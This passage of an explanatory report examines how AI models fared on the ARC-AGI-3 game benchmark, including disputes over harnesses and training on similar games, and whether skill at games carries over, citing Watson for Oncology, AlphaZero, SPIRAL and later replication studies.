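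ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but failed to commit to it. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. AI tools read the replays first and a person then checked the findings, and GPT-5.5 had to play in a special mode because its reasoning wasn't visible in the official one.

Later models described the games in a more useful form. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. For a piece in column *x* and a mirror in column *m*, such an equation might be 2*m* − *x*, which gives the column of the piece's image. If the mirror is in column 10, a piece in column 7 has its image in column 13. When the mirror moves to column 12, the same equation gives column 17, so the player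 doesn't have to work out the reflection again from scratch. Opus 4.7 had struggled with this kind of change. In the game ar25, it understood the mirror after four actions and discovered on the next level that the mirror could move, but then it began to assume rules that didn't exist.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch on 25 March, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, the best of the four leading models. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. The table shows the scores that followed. The foundation now reports scores under two kinds of harness, the software between the model and the game.

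| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. The paper takes this from the results for the year that the ARC Prize foundation published on 4 December. The foundation lists the 100% score under 17 November.

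Alberto had said in July that if the trend on the chart continued, scores would reach the benchmark's maximum by the end of the year. With an adapter, they reached it in less than two months.

Despite this rise, some models still scored very low. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the picture puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can be good at finding a rule in examples it is given and still be poor at finding one by experiment.

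ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model did this partly by writing down each game's rules in its own shorthand, which it then used to keep track of the game and plan.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $16 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved. The scoring rule doesn't count money or computation, though Chollet's idea of efficient learning could reasonably include both. The foundation does publish the cost of each run beside its score.

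### What the harness lets a model remember

The table's two columns differ because of an argument that began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, but it made little progress in these small puzzles. The staff found two causes of the low score in the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, enough for a model to lose the beginning of the level before it reaches the end.

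OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

This finding also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that has to interpret the game from scratch on every turn could easily appear unable to stick with an idea. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because it kept the same wrong theory for many turns.

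The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5 played the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones GPT-5.6 Sol played. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

The foundation had good reason to use a plain harness, because people who design one can build their own understanding of the games into it, and the score then partly measures that understanding. As an extreme example, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It had also hired researchers to build more general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested these on the rest. In a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke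 University. In bp35 it scored 0% with or without that harness.

The technical report concludes that performance with such a harness doesn't carry over from games its builders have seen to new ones, but its own example doesn't support this well. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the builders worked with, so the Duke harness apparently helped in one new game and failed in another. This is better evidence that a harness's benefit is unpredictable.

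In a reply to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He wrote that general settings any customer can turn on are fair, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. He accepted that companies' different settings create "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now publishes scores for both a standard harness and the provider's adapter. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, while the provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

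The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and machines have the same tools, and no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. The standard harness is useful for testing how well a model manages when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapters, so the choice of setup can reverse a ranking. With only 55 games, each model's score with the standard harness could have a standard error of five or six points, so Claude's 11-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

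The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said in September that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score used the adapter and Sol's used the standard harness. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter.

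TNW's headline goes too far, however, because both the model and the harness made a large difference. With the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. With reasoning kept and old material summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra nearly completed the harder ones.

### Practice on similar games

If a company trained its model on thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, a high score could be another case of skill that came from spending on training. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge objected in July that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant, because developers always beat such tests by preparing large collections of similar games.

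The foundation believes that something like this had already happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the possibilities so densely that any "new" puzzle is similar to one the model has already seen.

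The foundation's evidence comes from reasoning written by Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store each colour as a number, and the prompt gave the model only the numbers, without mentioning the puzzles' name or any colours. The model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is convincing evidence that Gemini had seen the format in training. It doesn't show how much the familiarity helped. It also doesn't show that Google prepared the model on purpose, since the older puzzles are widely available online.

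ARC-AGI-3 has better protection because its hidden games work differently from the public ones, so memorising the public games helps little. But the grid, colours and controls are public, so a company can still prepare by making its own games in the same format. The foundation says only that it will discount such preparation "to the extent possible".

The scores offer only indirect, inconclusive evidence of how much the models had practiced for these games. According to the technical report, dense training would reduce a model's need to adapt during the test. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" fits a model with a lot of relevant practice, but it also fits one that learns quickly by playing, since the adapter keeps a record of what has happened and the model can still write notes in its replies. Scores may have risen rapidly across three companies because the companies improved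 their models' general ability to explore, or because they trained for the same well-known benchmark.

In its April report, the foundation argued that language models "remain bound to task-specific training" and can automate work only where they have broad knowledge and exact feedback. Either Astra had plenty of practice at games like these, or that theory was wrong in April or out of date by September.

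A change of format would be a better test than more games of the same kind, much as McCarthy wanted to try chess programs on a wider board. OpenAI mentions a limited example. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model couldn't have memorised that game, but it could have learned a great deal from discussions of the original *Slay the Spire*, and each card's effect is written on it.

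### Games the machine wasn't built for

GPT-6 Astra worked out dozens of hidden games without being given the rules or any further training. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions than people on average. The objection that game-playing machines master only the games they were built for was fair for most of their history, but in its original form it is no longer true. Deep Blue could play only chess, and even the more flexible methods behind AlphaGo and Libratus needed fresh training for each new game.

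If models succeeded after practising on similar games, their success would support only the weaker claim that machines master the kinds of game they have practised. That would still be a much broader skill than any earlier game program had. Such practice would also make the models' efficiency harder to compare with that of the human testers, who could not train on the format, though many had presumably played other video games.

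Systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 have not kept up with the general models. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, a small neural network from the company Tufa Labs won with 12.6% by learning which actions would change the picture. That was far more than any general language model scored the following March, although the trial used only three hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition, with 72.6%, well below the best general models with their adapters. The competitors' programs had to run offline and faced a different set of hidden games, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. In poker, by contrast, specialised programs still win.

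The games are a limited sample of unfamiliar situations. People can finish each one in about 20 minutes, nothing changes while the player thinks, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. Finishing a level also clearly confirms that the player did something right, which many real tasks never do. According to ASCII, ARC Prize warns that a top score on a test with such closed environments does not prove general intelligence. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will set tasks that require a new idea rather than a clever use of existing ones.

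## Whether skill at a game carries over to other work

People have tried to carry success at games over to other work by reusing the method that built a winning program, by applying the finished program to a new task, and by training a model on games in the hope that it improves at other tasks. The evidence is strongest for reusing methods. The best-known attempt to apply a finished program to a new task went badly. Training on games has improved small language models' scores on reasoning tests, but the size of the gains is still disputed.

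### Watson in medicine

In October 2013 IBM and MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced a system, powered by Watson, to advise cancer doctors. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that it would interpret patients' records and the medical literature to help doctors choose treatments, beginning with leukaemia. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) adds that the plan included matching patients with clinical trials.

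The project cost about $62 million over more than four years. CIO reported that almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without board approval. According to a university audit quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, the system was not in clinical use in September 2016 and IBM had stopped supporting it.

The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and didn't judge whether the system gave good advice. IBM called the pilot "a success", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. The audit is good evidence that the project failed to deliver a working tool, but it can't show whether the software or the management was to blame.

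Watson for Oncology, a separate IBM product, was tested on real cases in several countries. It sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, found 26 studies of it. The system agreed with a hospital's team of specialists in anywhere from 23.2% to 95.83% of cases. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced cancers, and where hospitals had limited access to the recommended treatments.

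These studies sometimes defined agreement generously. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the team's choice was in either of Watson's top two categories. Agreement is also hard to interpret as a measure of quality, because it doesn't show whether patients did better, and when Watson and the doctors disagree, either may be wrong. In a Chinese study cited by *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, Watson matched doctors in 96.9% of lung cancers but 79.0% of breast cancers, and the main reason for disagreement was cost.

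The product also had less in common with the quiz machine than its name suggests. Its recommendations came mainly from treatment guidelines and from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and it used only limited machine learning. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics part of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

*Jeopardy!* was unusually well suited to the way IBM worked. Most clues have one short answer, often a name that appears in an encyclopedia. IBM had thousands of old clues with known answers, so it could mark every response immediately. Watson took three to five seconds a clue and could attempt 3,000 in less than five hours, so the team could quickly find out whether a change to the system had helped.

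A cancer patient's history may be spread over years of notes and test results. Several treatments may be reasonable, and the choice may depend on the patient's age or on what the hospital can afford. The outcome may take years to appear, and doctors never learn what a different treatment would have done.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an adviser raises five-year survival from 50% to 55%. With *n* patients in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/*n*). The hospital would need about 800 patients in each group for the improvement to equal two standard errors, and would then have to wait five years. IBM had retuned Watson for a different set of quiz questions in a few weeks, but those questions, like the original ones, came with answers to check against.

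### One algorithm for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero, a successor to DeepMind's AlphaGo, is a much better example of carry-over, because the same design learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by self-play. Earlier programmers had built their strongest chess and shogi programs around knowledge of each game, and nobody had managed to write good enough rules of thumb for Go. Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

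AlphaZero combines a neural network with search and learns from its own games, as KataGo does. DeepMind used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each one. The learning method therefore carried over between games, although the network that had mastered chess couldn't play shogi.

AlphaZero's learned judgement was good enough to make up for doing far less calculation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the specialised chess program it beat, examined 70 million. AlphaZero also made no use of the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, yet it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor built only for Go.

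AlphaZero needed the exact rules of each game. It used them to list the legal moves, work out the position after each imagined move, and decide who had won. Because the rules were exact, simulated games matched real ones, and the program could play as many as it needed. It also needed a clear result, since a win, loss or draw was its only feedback on how well it had played.

Learning by trial and error with a computed reward is harder to apply to medicine, because no program can calculate exactly how a patient will respond to a drug. It is more promising in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer or run a test. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) note in *GlyphBench* that reinforcement learning has improved language models in both fields. So the general approach has carried over beyond games, at least to work that a computer can mark.

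### SPIRAL: learning to reason from three small games

A language model that learns to play games might also pick up habits of reasoning that help with other problems. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models to play against themselves at noughts and crosses, Kuhn's three-card poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade goods they value differently. Each model wrote out its reasoning before every move and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training included no mathematics problems.

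Some games favour one side, so the raw result can mislead. A first player who usually wins shouldn't get much credit for winning again. The researchers therefore kept a running average *b* of the results *R* for each role in each game, and used the difference *A* to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage what the model had written:

*b* ← 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*, and *A* = *R* − *b*.

If the first player has averaged 0.4, a win (scored as 1) raises that average, *b*, to 0.43, and *A*, the result minus *b*, is 0.57. A loss (scored as −1) lowers *b* to 0.33 and gives *A* = −1.33, so the loss, which is the more surprising result, has more effect. Without this correction, a model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

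Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Average before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
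| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's average to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games. Training against random opponents brought no improvement. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but gained less on the reasoning tests than models that trained against themselves. Liu and colleagues think it learned to exploit that opponent's habits, whereas an opponent that keeps improving forces a model to keep reasoning.

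To find out what had carried over, the researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, unsurprisingly, since few mathematics problems call for it. These figures fit the idea that games teach general habits, but they don't prove it. A model might work through separate cases more often in mathematics because training made it write out its reasoning more fully.

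### Weak baselines and answer formats

The three "base" models in the table, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. A base model may be able to solve a problem but lose points because it rambles or gives its answer in a form the marking program can't read. Training on games that require a clearly marked move could fix this without improving the model's reasoning.

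Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection to seven well-known papers on reinforcement learning, though SPIRAL wasn't one of them. In most of the seven, the starting models scored well below their published results, which made the training look more effective than it was. One of the papers reported that a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 28.8 with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from something else.

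This criticism applies less to SPIRAL. On the two tests outside mathematics, the Qwen base models' starting scores were measured with worked examples, which would have shown the models how to answer. Qwen3-4B-Base still gained 9.5 and 11.3 points on those tests. The models that played random opponents also practised giving moves in the required form, but didn't improve.

The mathematics scores are less reliable because research groups report different starting scores for the same model. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, Liu and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base at 29.4%, while *R-Diverse* (2026) scored it at 38.2%. The trained model's 42.6% is a gain of 13 points over the first figure but only 4 over the second. Across all six mathematics tests, using the starting scores from *R-Diverse* cuts the average gain from 10.5 points to 7.8. This comparison is rough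 because the *R-Diverse* set-up might also have raised the trained model's score.

A partial replication found a smaller effect. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the same base model to compare it with their own method.

| Test | Gain reported by Liu and colleagues (points) | Gain in the rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
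| AIME 2025 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 19.2 | −5.0 |
| Minerva | 13.2 | 18.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| Average | 10.5 | 4.4 |

The average gain in the rerun is less than half the original gain, and half of the rerun's gain comes from Minerva, where Feng and colleagues reported an especially low score of 24.3% for the untrained model. The competition results are noisy. Each AIME has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so a five-point fall on AMC 2023 is a difference of two problems. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each competition problem, while the rerun's scores appear to come from single attempts.

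The rerun may also have been shorter. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours for a training run, compared with about 200 on faster processors for the original. They also had some interest in SPIRAL doing badly, because they were proposing a rival method. Their method did better on seven of the eight tests, but it used GPT-4 to reward reasoning that looked abstract, so those models weren't learning from the games alone.

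*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model on records of a program searching for good moves raised its average on six mathematics tests from 24.1% to 36.6%. Another limit is that games could add little when models reasoned at length before answering, because their mathematics scores were already near the maximum.

### Are games better practice than anything else?

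Even if game training improves reasoning, other training might work just as well. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly, again starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. They had a language model write 26 new games, and rejected any game that a second model programmed differently from the same description. A larger model then played the games, and they trained the Qwen model to imitate its play.

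| Training | Average on 13 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the same larger model on reasoning problems that weren't games | 60.8% |
| Imitating play in the larger collection of games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Imitating the larger model on ordinary problems improved scores by 15.3 points, compared with 17 points for the larger collection of games. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from copying a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. The larger collection of games added 1.7 points and self-play another 2.4, which are useful but much smaller gains.

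Experiments with pictures gave similar results. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an image-reading model on the video game Snake and on a puzzle about rotated objects. Its average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on visual mathematics and from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic about scenes of solid shapes. A control model trained on Snake with random answers marked as correct barely improved, so practising the format wasn't enough. But a model trained on mathematics did almost as well on the same arithmetic, scoring 79.3%. The games also involved some mathematics, because the prompts included hints such as measuring the distance to the nearest apple.

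Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat that mathematics-trained model by 28.7 points on geometry. The margin is doubtful because the mathematics-trained model scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, while the model it was built from had scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like the result of answers in the wrong format than of lost knowledge of geometry.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues made the most careful comparison of training on games with training on other subjects. They used the same reinforcement-learning recipe to train three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested these copies and the untrained model on 3,100 new puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. The game-trained copy solved 63.5%, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3%, the programming-trained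 copy 59.0% and the untrained model 56.0%.

The gain over the untrained model is much too large to come from the choice of puzzles, and it doesn't depend on the games in the collection. In a run with a shorter limit on answers, the score on the 23 kinds of puzzle that weren't games rose from 48.5% to 58.1%. The lead of 1.2 points over the mathematics-trained copy is less certain, because the researchers trained each copy only once and a second run might reverse the order. The comparison also covers only 100 problems in each rival subject, far fewer than developers normally use.

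On mathematics competitions, the game-trained copy scored 78.4%, almost the same as the model had scored before. Results for programming depend on the kind of test. In the rerun of SPIRAL, the model solved 77.4% of short programming exercises, up from 67.9%, and *ChessArena* (2025) reports that a model trained on chess also improved at programming problems. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software projects, is closer to paid work. The game-trained copy's score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one version of SWE-bench and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, and either change could be due to chance.
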